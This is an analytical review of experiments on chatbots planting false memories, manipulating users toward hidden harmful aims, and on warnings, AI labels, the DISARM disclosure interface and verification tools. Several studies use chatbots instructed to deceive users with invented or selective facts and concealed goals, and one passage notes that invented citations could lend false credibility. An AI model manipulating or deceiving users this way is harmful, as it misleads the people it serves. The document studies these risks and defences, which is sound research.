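A user can check a chatbot's claim against an article they read earlier only if they remember the article correctly. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could interfere with that memory. Each of 180 people read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK, then did a short unrelated task. They were divided into five groups of 36. One group did nothing more, two read an honest or a misleading AI summary of the article, and two discussed the article with an honest or a misleading chatbot.

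Everyone then judged whether each of 15 points had been in the article. Ten had been, and five were misinformation. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that people who had talked to the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points and recognised the fewest true ones. They were also less confident in their correct memories than people in the honest groups.

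The test included both true and false points, so it shows that these people had become worse at telling them apart, not just more likely to say yes.

The effect of the misleading summary is less clear. According to the abstract, the summary increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance. With 36 people per group, the study had 80% power only for effects of about 0.67 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

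Some of these errors may come from trust in the chatbot rather than faulty memory. A person who trusts the chatbot to describe the article faithfully might answer yes because the chatbot mentioned a point, without remembering reading it. Either way, the person would attribute the chatbot's claim to the article.

In an earlier experiment using simulated witness interviews, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared a generative chatbot with a scripted chatbot, a survey and a control group, with 200 participants in total. The generative chatbot produced more than three times as many immediate false memories as the control condition. In one exchange, it confirmed a participant's mistaken belief that the robbers had come by car, repeated it and explained why it mattered. A printed summary can't give this kind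 of immediate feedback, which Chan and colleagues suggest strengthens the error.

### Correction after the event

Costello and colleagues could not ethically leave participants believing claims a chatbot had made up, so everyone who had heard arguments for a conspiracy theory read a notice that the AI might have used false information. These participants then had a second conversation, in which another copy of GPT-4o was given the full transcript of the first and rebutted each false claim.

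After the correction, belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points below its starting level. One participant initially rated the idea that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour at 49 out of 100, then at 99 after the misleading conversation and 10 after the correction.

The correction also seems to have been selective. In the fourth experiment, people whose chatbot had argued against their theory also had a corrective conversation, and their belief stayed low. If the correction had made people reject whatever the first chatbot told them, their belief should have risen again. A stricter test would correct people after an honest chatbot had argued for a conspiracy that really happened, to see whether they still believed in it.

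The rebuttals gave people something to replace the bad advice, which Smith and colleagues say a manipulated person usually lacks. But conditions were ideal, because the correction came within minutes, reached everyone, and drew on a full record of the first chatbot's statements and instructions. Outside a laboratory, someone would first have to discover the manipulation. Rebutting false claims would also help less where the chatbot had misled people with true ones. The notice and the rebuttals always came together, so the experiments can't show whether an admission of deceit would have been enough on its own.

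### Why persuasion results are not manipulation results

Much larger claims about AI's influence come from research on political persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues report that large experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that the factual richness of a model's replies mattered more than the model's size or whether it tailored the argument to the person. Akbulut and colleagues also cite evidence that models can be more persuasive than political consultants and people with a financial incentive to persuade.

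A large persuasive effect is not necessarily a sign of harm. Someone who hears good evidence for a policy and changes their mind has responded as they should. If researchers counted every fall in belief in a false conspiracy theory as evidence of manipulation, they would rate the chatbots that best correct such beliefs as the most dangerous.

Even if facts persuade people, the truth doesn't necessarily have an advantage. Costello and colleagues found that invented facts and selectively chosen facts also persuade people, because people can't easily check claims in the middle of a conversation. Research on persuasion therefore shows how much a conversation can change people's views, but not whether those views become more accurate.

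Akbulut and colleagues measure the process and the outcome of manipulation separately. The process is manipulative if it undermines a person's ability to reason, whether or not it changes their beliefs or behaviour. The outcome is a change in belief or behaviour, which they call "persuasive efficacy" because ordinary argument may have produced some of it. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Researchers could not test that threshold directly without harming people.

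### Reasons for doubt

Nobody in Sabour and colleagues' study had to live with their choice, so they may have had little reason to resist a friendly assistant. The financial decisions in Akbulut and colleagues' study partly address this concern, because people believed that real money was at stake. The share who staked it was ten percentage points higher after talking to the model with tactics than after reading the cards. But the amounts were small, and the effects on policy donations and supplement trials were slight or absent.

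Both studies also gave people little chance to check what they were told. The products in Sabour and colleagues' study had no names to look up, and Akbulut and colleagues did not let participants leave the browser window. Both studies may therefore overstate the effect on users who are willing to check.

All the main results on misleading chatbots also come from questions that people answered soon after the conversation. The belief changes that lasted two months in Costello's 2024 study came from accurate arguments against conspiracy theories, and false beliefs might fade sooner. Chan and colleagues provide some evidence that planted details can last. They report false memories in 29.2% of people a week after misleading questions, though the questions came from a survey rather than a chatbot. Better evidence will be hard to get because researchers who mislead people have to correct them promptly.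 However, a manipulator may not need the belief to last if the user buys something or sends money before the conversation ends.

Even the immediate effects on belief were moderate. A rise of 12 to 14 points moved people from unsure about a theory to slightly in favour of it, and only 7% of those in the first experiment moved by 40 points or more. The participants had also chosen theories they were undecided about, so committed sceptics might have moved less. Frequent AI users were harder to move in either direction, which fits Maynard's suggestion that people may learn to be more vigilant. But their experience did not make them resist false arguments in particular. Akbulut and colleagues add that a small harm to each person could still add up to a large harm to society if enough people use the same system.

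The evidence for many of the classic tactics is weak, but Sabour and colleagues' results suggest that a hidden aim and a plausible recommendation are often enough to manipulate users. In their money scenarios, 28.9% of people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the assistant had a list of tactics, compared with 13.2% when it had only the aim. These percentages represent about 11 and 5 people, so the difference is uncertain. If the difference is real, the tactics mainly made the manipulation easier to notice, and users who had learned to recognise them would still miss manipulation that didn't use them.

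## Warnings, labels and disclosures

Chatbots commonly display a short notice that their answers may be wrong. The notice can protect users only if they see it, take it as a reason for caution, and apply it to the answer on the screen. Applying it is the hardest part, because a notice that appears with every answer doesn't help users identify which answers are wrong.

### Seeing and understanding a general notice

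Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, tested whether a disclaimer's position matters by showing 52 people short paragraphs of general guidance about money, health or AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer. The others had one in small text at the end, in bold at the end or in a banner at the top. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the paragraph, how likely it was to be correct, and how much the disclaimer had influenced them. Influence averaged 3.23 for small text, 3.40 for bold text and 3.26 for the banner. Position had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for each person giving several ratings.

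Paragraphs with no disclaimer averaged 3.12 on the same question. Participants may have been thinking of a disclaimer they saw earlier, or picked a middling number because they had to give one. Either way, most of each rating was unrelated to the disclaimer beside it. The best position added only 0.28 points, or about 0.2 standard deviations, an effect that a study of this size could well miss.

Todkar also sees signs of "banner blindness", the habit of overlooking familiar notices, because banners on the AI paragraphs averaged only 3.11. But that average comes from about 40 ratings, too few to distinguish it from the 3.40 for bold text. A more direct test would be to ask people afterwards whether they had seen a disclaimer and what it was about.

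In written comments, some participants wrongly took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty. One explained that the AI seemed aware of its limitations, which made the information more believable. This would be a fair inference about a person, since someone who admits ignorance on one question deserves more belief on the next. But a fixed sentence attached to every answer is no evidence that any of those answers is candid. The comments do not show how many people read disclaimers this way. Todkar reports average trust by subject and by persuasive wording rather than by disclaimer, so the study does not establish that disclaimers raise trust overall.

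Not knowing that AI makes mistakes is probably not the main obstacle, at least in the United States. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) report that 70% of the 1,503 adults they surveyed in May 2025 thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to a question about checking, 75% said they check at least some of the time, though people may well report more checking than they do. About 11% said they check when an answer looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, which can miss errors that look plausible. Others had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the answers.

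The survey also asked people to highlight the words they liked or disliked in sample notices. "Verify the results" drew four times as many likes as dislikes, while "AI can make mistakes" drew only 1.5 times as many. Kelley and colleagues therefore advise companies to replace vague, repeated warnings with specific advice on checking. Respondents also asked how they should check, on which subjects the AI is less reliable, and how often it is wrong.

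The survey measured preferences, and people can like a notice that doesn't help them. Respondents also liked phrases about AI "constantly improving", which are unlikely to make anyone more careful. Google ran the survey with the Ad Council Research Institute and, because it sells AI, has its own reasons to favour notices that users find pleasant.

### What a general notice could do at best

A notice that lowers confidence in every answer equally just makes people accept fewer answers. It can improve discrimination only indirectly, by prompting people to check. Suppose it makes users check an extra share u of the wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted, and a check exposes the error with probability s. Then

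New F = F × (1 − u × s)

Participants in Shaw and Nave's main experiment accepted 79.8% of wrong answers. If the notice led users to check one in ten of the wrong answers they would otherwise accept, and each check had an 80% chance of finding the error, acceptance would fall only to 73.4%.

Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the familiar ChatGPT warning in a randomised trial with 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. Students then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, explaining why the other diagnosis was correct, and could change their answer. In one of the two trial arms, the feedback came with a prominent notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

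The trial was too imprecise to rule out an effect of the notice. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the notice could have cut the rate of changes to about 8% or raised it to about 32%. Few students followed ChatGPT, which also left little room for a reduction. Kiyak and colleagues suggest that the students' trust was already close to the point below which further caution makes no difference. Shaw and Nave's participants had much more room to become cautious, because they accepted most of a chatbot's wrong answers.

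More importantly, the trial could not have detected whether the notice helped students tell good feedback from bad. The researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, and the feedback always disagreed with the student, so changing an answer was neither a mistake nor an improvement. There was only one hint of an effect. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those given the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those without it, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.059). If the difference is real, the notice led more students to explain their disagreement but did not change what they decided.

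### A warning timed to the moment of overtrust

A system could warn users only when they seem to trust it too much. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that continually updates two scores, one for the user's trust and one for the system's trustworthiness. When the trust score exceeds the trustworthiness score by too much, the chatbot shows the warning "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." Fifteen people used it for tasks in hiring, finance or law, which produced 144 logged steps.

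On 26 steps where the scores indicated overtrust and users got only this fixed warning, the trust score stayed the same 21 times. Ding and colleagues call the warning "largely inert". But the score also stayed the same on 19 of 29 steps where trust seemed about right and the design shows no warning, and after 16 of 25 deliberate drops in the quality of the chatbot's answers. Because the score usually stayed the same in all three cases, the lack of change after a warning is weak evidence that the warning had no effect.

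The label of overtrust is doubtful because the trustworthiness score started from the model's result on a general knowledge test and changed only when an observer judged that something relevant had occurred. Ding and colleagues present the study as a trial run of the system rather than a test of cause and effect, and its numbers are best read that way.

Users' trust shifted much more often when the system also changed its answer, for instance by correcting a mistake or adding an explanation. It shifted on 19 of 21 such steps, rising on 14 and falling on 5. But when users already trusted the system too much, adding an explanation raised their trust further on three steps out of four.

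### Warnings about particular weaknesses

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of how people handle AI errors. They distinguish scepticism, verification and reliance, because a user may doubt an answer without checking it, or check it without finding the mistake. Most of the studies recorded only reliance, so it is hard to know why a warning failed. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects in the review, and a disclaimer tested alongside two other interventions generally failed to make reliance more appropriate.

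In one study in the review, Spearing and colleagues gave people a message in advance that discredited AI as a source of information. The message lowered their general trust in AI as a source, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced their reasoning as much as before.

Cabrera and colleagues got better results by describing where an AI system tends to fail. In three subject areas, these descriptions helped people find errors and rely on the system more appropriately. Suppose 20 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong, and 15 of those errors are among its 25 answers about drug doses. A user who is told this and checks the 25 dose answers can find 15 errors, while a user who checks 25 answers at random will find about five.

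A company can only give such a description if it knows where its system fails, and it has to update the description when the system changes. Blanchard and colleagues also found no study that compared risky topics with safe ones in the same experiment, so it is unclear whether people would become more careful only about risky topics, such as drug doses, or about everything.

Companies have reason to post general notices whether or not they work, because the notices are cheap and may seem to limit liability. But when Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Blanchard and colleagues write that the company posting a disclaimer usually also advertises the system as reliable, which works against any doubt the disclaimer raises.

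### Labels on AI-written text

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires AI-generated content to be identifiable. Such labels show who or what wrote a message, but users have to decide for themselves whether that makes it more or less likely to be true.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested AI-authorship labels on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each person read a message written by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes or making social media platforms liable for harmful posts. One group was told that an expert AI model wrote the message, another that a human policy expert did, and a third was told nothing about the author. On average, the messages moved support for the policy by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

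The AI label made almost no difference. People who saw it moved 0.11 points more than people who saw no label, with a 95% interval from 1.73 points less to 1.96 more. Compared with the human label, the AI label reduced the movement by 1.04 points, a difference that could also be due to chance. In the published version of the study, 92.0% of those who saw a label believed it, so disbelief does not explain these results.

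This null result is much more informative than the one from the medical students, because the interval largely rules out an AI label reducing persuasion by more than about 1.7 points, or roughly a sixth of the messages' effect. Older participants, however, responded about 3.1 points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. The study dates from July 2024, and attitudes to AI text may have changed since.

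The label's wording may have made the AI's messages more persuasive, because "expert AI model" sounds impressive. A label required by law would probably just state that the text is AI-generated. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies on which few people have firm views, and used messages built on evidence and expert opinion. The researchers suggest that readers find such arguments credible whoever wrote them, and that a label might have a larger effect on a message that imitates a personal story.

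Other experiments have found a penalty for AI labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people found arguments less persuasive under an AI label than under a human one, especially when the human was supposedly an expert. In another, people rated an AI adviser as less competent once they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. A labelling law would achieve less than the first comparison suggests, because without the law most AI text would carry no label rather than a false claim of human expertise. In Gallegos and colleagues' unlabelled group, 31% already assumed that an AI had written the message.

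Even a label that reduced persuasion might not protect anyone. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in their messages, so if a label had made the messages less persuasive, people would have been discounting sound information. That seems to have happened in other studies. According to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026), Ji and Zhang found that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this. In a study of 554 people, Ballot and colleagues found that talking to a language model reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when people thought they were talking to a human.

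A label disclosing AI authorship would apply equally to an honest medical chatbot and to the one secretly promoting a herbal supplement. To tell them apart, a user needs to know the chatbot's goal.

### How DISARM exposes tactics and aims

Smith and colleagues designed DISARM to supply that information during the conversation. They first tried a prototype on 12 people from their own networks, all aged 22 to 35 and with a degree or studying for one. Each person talked to a manipulative chatbot and then reviewed the conversation with a researcher.

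The prototype had a permanent side panel that listed every tactic the chatbot had used so far. People found it overwhelming and rarely used it. They preferred small tags attached to the replies, and one said the tags named a feeling of being pushed. The first warning sometimes appeared before they had finished reading the reply it referred to. The chatbot was so blatant that some people noticed the manipulation without help, so the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment.

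The final version works like this:

1. The user exchanges three messages with the chatbot as usual.
2. After the third reply, a compulsory notice appears in the middle of the screen. It warns that the chatbot could be manipulative and names the kind of pressure in the latest reply. A short tutorial follows.
3. From then on, a tag marks each reply that uses a manipulative tactic and classifies the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Earlier replies get tags too.
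4. If the user opens a tagged reply, the interface highlights the relevant phrase, names the tactic, explains how it may work on the reader and identifies the hidden incentive behind it.
5. A summary, modelled on a nutrition label, gives the share of replies that used a tactic, the tactics and incentives so far, and what a better assistant would have done. Users can open it at any time, and it appears in full at the end.

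In the experiment, 488 Americans chose a topic they wanted advice on from a few for which their earlier ratings showed low belief and low confidence. They each sent seven to ten messages to a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which had instructions to steer them towards a harmful aim without revealing that aim. For example, it might encourage someone who asked about managing money to make risky decisions. The researchers randomly assigned 238 people to use DISARM and 250 to use an ordinary chat window.

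Without DISARM, belief in the statement the chatbot promoted rose by 15.3 points on a 100-point scale, from 37.5 to 52.8. With DISARM, it rose by 3.3 points, from 35.5 to 38.8. Adjusted for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% interval 7.9 to 16.3). The table gives the size of the difference between the groups on this and other measures.

| Measure | Difference between groups (d) | Direction with DISARM |
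|---|---|---|
| Belief shift towards the chatbot's aim | 0.50 | Smaller |
| Change in confidence in one's own belief | 0.02 | No real difference |
| Chatbot seems ethical | 0.85 | Lower |
| Chatbot seems to have good intentions | 0.84 | Lower |
| Chatbot seems reliable | 0.78 | Lower |
| Advice seems biased | 0.67 | Higher |
| Chatbot seems capable | 0.52 | Lower |
| Plans to act on some of the advice | 0.52 | Lower |

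An effect of 0.50 is substantial for a change to a chat window, but people varied a great deal. If the changes in each group followed a bell curve, there would be about a 64% chance that a randomly chosen person without DISARM moved further towards the chatbot's aim than a randomly chosen person with it. With no effect, the chance would be 50%.

People's plans to act on the advice changed less than their opinion of the chatbot's character. They may have reasoned that a dishonest adviser can still be right, since their view of its ability also fell comparatively little. Or they may have recognised the manipulation without working out what to do about it. Smith and colleagues cite older research on conflicts of interest in which disclosure backfired because people felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. This study found no such effect, but it used plans to act as a proxy for reliance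 and did not track what participants did afterwards.

Confidence rose by about 11 points in both groups. People without DISARM had therefore become more confident in a belief that the chatbot had shaped. The DISARM group also became more confident, although their belief had hardly changed and they considered the chatbot biased.

### Where the tags came from

Before each reply, the chatbot had to plan which tactic and hidden incentive to use. The DISARM interface took its tags from this plan and did not detect the manipulation itself. Smith and colleagues chose this design to test disclosure separately from the accuracy of a detector. Outside a laboratory, a company that manipulates its users will not hand over the plan, so a protective tool would have to work from the text alone.

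They tried that as well. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, and a language model labelled the same replies. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The model's kappa with the researchers was between 0.01 and 0.11. If chance alone would produce agreement on half the replies, a kappa of 0.1 means agreement on 55%. The researchers agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.35 to 0.49. This suggests that a better model would not solve the whole problem, because a detector has no clear standard to meet if two specialists often disagree about whether a sentence is manipulative.

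The disagreement is understandable, because honest advice uses many of the tactics on the researchers' list, which include flattery and appeals to authority. A chatbot that correctly urges a woman to take her blood-pressure tablets may cite medical guidelines and mention the risk of a stroke. A detector that looks only at the wording could mark both the citation and the warning as pressure.

False alarms would be common even with a much better detector. Suppose one conversation in 100 is manipulative, and a detector catches 90% of those but flags 10% of honest conversations. Out of 10,000 conversations, it flags 90 manipulative ones and 990 honest ones, so about 8% of its warnings are justified.

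### The missing honest chatbot

Every participant in the experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot. Without two more groups who talk to an honest one, the results cannot show whether participants became better at telling manipulative chatbots from honest ones or just more distrustful of chatbots in general.

Some of the honest chatbot's replies would also need false tags, since any real detector would produce them. Another group talking to the manipulative chatbot could see tags on randomly chosen replies. If random tags protected people as well as accurate ones, the protection would come from the warning itself rather than the explanation.

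At the end of the experiment, everyone learned of the chatbot's hidden aim and rated AI assistants in general, which provides one measure of wider distrust. Belief that such assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell by 0.32 standard deviations more in the DISARM group than in the other group. Ratings of competence and honesty fell by similar amounts in both groups. Some loss of trust is reasonable after meeting a manipulative chatbot, but people who then trust honest ones less will miss good advice.

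Participants received the notice, tutorial, tags, explanations and summary together, so it is also unclear which of them worked. The blunt notice after the third reply might account for most of the effect. If so, the reason it worked when the medical students' notice did not would be less its detail than its timing, its wording and the fact that nobody could miss it. No experiment has yet used the same chatbot to compare a general notice, a compulsory alarm and a detailed disclosure.

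DISARM also revealed the tactics and the aim behind them. Revealing the aim may be more useful, since Sabour and colleagues' assistant steered people about as well without a list of tactics. The aim is also sometimes easier to disclose. A company that sells a supplement could say so in one line, without any detector. The disclosure would have to come from the company or from someone able to compel it.

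The chatbot was also instructed to back off whenever a user resisted, which real chatbots may not do. If DISARM led people to push back, they would then have faced less manipulation, which would account for part of the smaller belief shift. The researchers classified users' messages only in the DISARM group, so there is no way to compare how often the two groups resisted.

Even in the DISARM group, 40.5% of the 1,927 messages showed no resistance. People who wrote more messages without resistance moved further towards the chatbot's aim, though this may be because people who were harder to persuade argued more. Smith and colleagues worry that such an interface could become a "protective honeypot" that makes people feel safe to keep talking to a manipulator. Leaving the conversation is sometimes the best response, but participants had to send at least seven messages.

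When people resisted, they mostly disputed the advice based on their own reasoning and circumstances, or asked for something more specific. They asked for another point of view in about 5.5% of messages, and for a source or other proof in only 21 messages (1.1%).

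## Checking a claim against evidence

People who talked to DISARM's manipulative chatbot rarely asked it for proof, and a dishonest chatbot would be a poor source of proof. A user can also look outside the conversation by opening a cited page, searching the web or asking a pharmacist. Checking helps only if the user notices a reason to do it, spends the time and effort, finds relevant evidence, reads it correctly and revises their belief.

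Checking a claim can fail at any step. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that ginger treats cancer better than chemotherapy. The user may never doubt it, or may doubt it but be too tired to look it up. A search may lead to a page by a company that sells ginger. The user may find a study of ginger for nausea and misread it as one about tumours. Or the user may read a clear rebuttal and still believe the chatbot.

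### What a check is worth

A simple product combines the steps:

Protection = uptake × chance that the check exposes the falsehood × chance that the user then revises

Protection here means the share of wrong answers that users would otherwise have accepted but now reject. Uptake covers noticing a reason to check and making the effort to do so, and exposure covers finding the evidence and reading it correctly. The earlier estimate for general notices left out revision because it assumed that everyone who saw an error corrected it.

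The table sets uptake at one half, roughly the rate in a recent experiment with an optional checking button. The other probabilities are assumptions. The last column starts from 79.8%, the share of wrong answers that Shaw and Nave's participants accepted.

| Kind of falsehood | Uptake | Check exposes it | User then revises | Protection | Wrong answers still accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain factual error, good source at hand | 50% | 90% | 90% | 40.5% | 47.5% |
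| Error on a disputed question | 50% | 50% | 80% | 20% | 63.8% |
| True statements that leave out the main evidence | 50% | 10% | 80% | 4% | 76.6% |

A check protects people only when they use it, so even a perfect check would stop only half of these errors. Getting more people to check doesn't help much if the check is weak. Even if everyone checked, protection against misleading omissions would be only 8%.

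A check can also cast doubt on a right answer, for instance when a search turns up an outdated page. Take the disputed question, with a chatbot that is right 80% of the time and a user who accepts 92.7% of its right answers. Checking prevents about 3.2 errors in every 100 answers. If it wrongly casts doubt on more than about 11% of the right answers the user checks, the user rejects more right answers than the check saves from error. (This leaves out a benefit of checking, which is that it may rescue right answers the user would otherwise have rejected.)

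Checking takes time too. Fifty checks prevent 3.2 errors, so if each check takes a minute, preventing one error takes about 16 minutes. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, it takes about an hour. As chatbots improve, checking less may be sensible for film trivia, though probably not for drug doses.

These figures hold only if users are equally likely to check right and wrong answers. Someone who can pick out the doubtful answers gets more protection for the same effort, so protection also depends on what prompts people to check.

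### What prompts people to check

Researchers have rarely measured what makes people check a claim. Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, six examined verification and only two examined scepticism.

The review describes two ways users become sceptical of an answer. They may notice that it contradicts itself or conflicts with something they know, or they may know that chatbots often make mistakes on the subject, for example with citations or policy details. A wrong answer that reads well and concerns an unfamiliar subject may not raise doubt in either way.

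Telling people to check a claim may not help. *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of an item to see how each affects people's choices. Cues to verify an AI search result did not make people more likely to choose to check it. People were more likely to check when they were sceptical of the information, and less likely when it cited highly credible sources.

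People can reasonably check a well-sourced claim less often if the citations are real and support the claim. But a chatbot built to mislead can name a respected newspaper as its source just as easily as an honest chatbot can. The experiment measured what people said they would do in hypothetical searches, and they may check less often in practice because checking takes effort.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues with the fictional AI system Theta, when replies included links, participants opened at least one for 26.6% of the right answers and 25.0% of the wrong ones, so they weren't singling out wrong answers to check. Clicking depended much more on the person. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one for each of the four answers that had them.

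### An optional button and a compulsory one

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify* (2026), compared being able to check a claim with actually checking it. They randomly assigned 477 people to eight groups, which combined two conversational styles with four levels of support for checking. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that participants believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose one question from a set and received an answer containing false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy.

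Some groups had no way to check the answer, and some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer. Using it was optional for some of these groups and required for the rest. Participants then rated how credible they found the chatbot.

The more conversational version raised trust. According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you, but a simple habit can help you*, it made small talk, remembered details and typed out its replies gradually, while the plainer version gave immediate, impersonal answers. People were randomly assigned a version, so the difference in style caused the difference in trust.

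The reason for the effect is less certain. The journal article attributes it to a weakening of the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements. In an earlier conference abstract, also based on 477 people, Liao and Sundar instead emphasised social presence, the feeling of dealing with another person.

The icon alone was not enough to lower trust, and Digital Trends reports that just seeing a button had almost no effect. Random assignment makes this a fair test of offering the button, but probably not a very sensitive one. About 120 people would have had the optional button. If half of them pressed it and pressing it lowered trust by 0.5 standard deviations, the group's average would fall by only 0.25 standard deviations. A comparison with 120 people who had no button would detect a difference that small about half the time.

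Trust fell among people who pressed the button. Where pressing was optional, this may partly be because people who already doubted the claim, such as that ginger beats chemotherapy, had more reason to press. Everyone in the compulsory group had to press, so a lower average there than in the group with no button would show that checking itself reduced trust. However, McVerry describes the fall for everyone who clicked and gives no separate result for the compulsory group.

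About half of those with a free choice checked the answer. McVerry writes "nearly half" and Digital Trends "exactly half", but with about 120 people, the 95% interval is roughly 41% to 59% either way. People may well check less often outside the laboratory, because participants thought they were testing a new product, had only one answer to check, and could use the button instead of searching for evidence.

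As in the DISARM experiment, the chatbot gave everyone misleading answers, so the results can't show whether the button would also have made people reject correct health advice.

### Links to sources

Kim and colleagues randomly varied whether Theta's reply was right or wrong, whether it explained its answer and whether it included three links to sources. The links did not make people reject more right answers. The d′ values below are calculated from the two rates of agreement.

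| Theta's reply | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Answer with links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Answer with explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Answer with explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

Adding links to a bare answer raised agreement with right answers by about six points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten. The links therefore improved people's judgement regardless of whether the system was usually right or usually wrong. When the reply also had an explanation, the links still helped, but less. Explanations without links raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Some d′ values are negative because the researchers chose questions whose wrong answers seemed more plausible than the right ones.

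Participants who opened a link also answered more accurately than those who saw links but opened none. When Theta was wrong, they got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2%. When Theta was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%. Participants chose whether to click, so part of these gaps may exist because those who did were more careful or knowledgeable. In the more reliable randomised comparison, people rejected about 27.5% of Theta's wrong answers when they had links and 19.5% when they didn't, averaged over replies with and without explanations.

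That eight-point gain is surprisingly large, given that people opened the links only a quarter of the time. If the links helped only when opened, opening them would have had to raise the rejection rate for wrong answers by about 32 points. The people who clicked would then have rejected only about 5% of wrong answers without the links, which is hard to believe of people careful enough to click. Some people may have learned something from the web addresses alone, or chance may have inflated the gain.

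When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time, so low use of the links was only part of the problem. The links were real and relevant, and the pages were mostly accurate, but the researchers had picked three links at random from a longer list. Some pages may not have settled the question, or people may not have read far enough. Those who opened links spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question, about a minute longer than those who didn't.

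In the think-aloud study by the same team, a participant asked ChatGPT how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT's answer used the wrong board size. The participant first accepted the answer, then looked at the sources and saw the mistake. However, in four of the 30 tasks where people checked sources, they still ended up agreeing with a wrong answer.

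Links also made people more confident, whether or not Theta was right. When a bare answer was wrong, adding links raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, even though fewer people agreed with the answer. Some participants said the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had gone against Theta when it gave no links.

This reaction is dangerous when the links are bad. *Just Checking* (2025) reports a 2025 finding by Li and Aral that people trust AI-written content more when it includes citations, even if the citations are wrong or invented. A reader who opens an invented citation may discover the problem, but a reader who only sees it is worse off than with no citation. In Theta's case, people left the links unopened about three quarters of the time, so a chatbot that attached invented links to its answers could gain credibility from most users at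 little risk.

General search results may not improve people's judgement as Theta's links did. In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, Huang and Hong had 15 people judge ChatGPT's answers to health questions, with and without web search results. With the results, participants tended to view both right and wrong answers favourably, which suggests that search results can reassure people even when an answer is wrong. However, only two of the 30 answers were wrong, so the study provides little evidence about how well search exposes errors.

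### Full text, passages or an explanation

Opening a source helps little if the reader can't find the relevant sentence in it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared three ways of helping people check an answer against a document. Participants judged facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of these answers were wrong.

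One group had only the full article, which they could scroll and search. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, according to a standard search method that scores paragraphs by the words they share with it. The last group saw an explanation by a language model, which had instructions to justify the answer. (For some wrong answers, the model explained why the answer was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations.)

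The wrong answers were hard to spot without the source. One article reported that leaving carrion out for predators reduced attacks on the nests of capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22% and increased the number of chicks per hen by 130%. In the false version, breeding success rose 35% and predator sightings fell 70%, which also sounds like a finding from a conservation study.

People checked answers faster with passages than with the full text, and about as accurately. Explanations also saved time, but people accepted more of the AI's answers and missed more of its errors. This fits Blanchard and colleagues' distinction between sources, which reduce the effort of checking, and explanations, which can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to test. Readers can compare the answer with the article's own figures in a passage, whereas the system produces an explanation to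 support the answer.

Similar overall accuracy doesn't fully settle whether using passages made people less likely to accept right answers. With 30% of answers wrong, a seven-percentage-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers would exactly offset a three-point drop for right ones. But the result does rule out a large drop in acceptance of right answers without a compensating drop for wrong ones.

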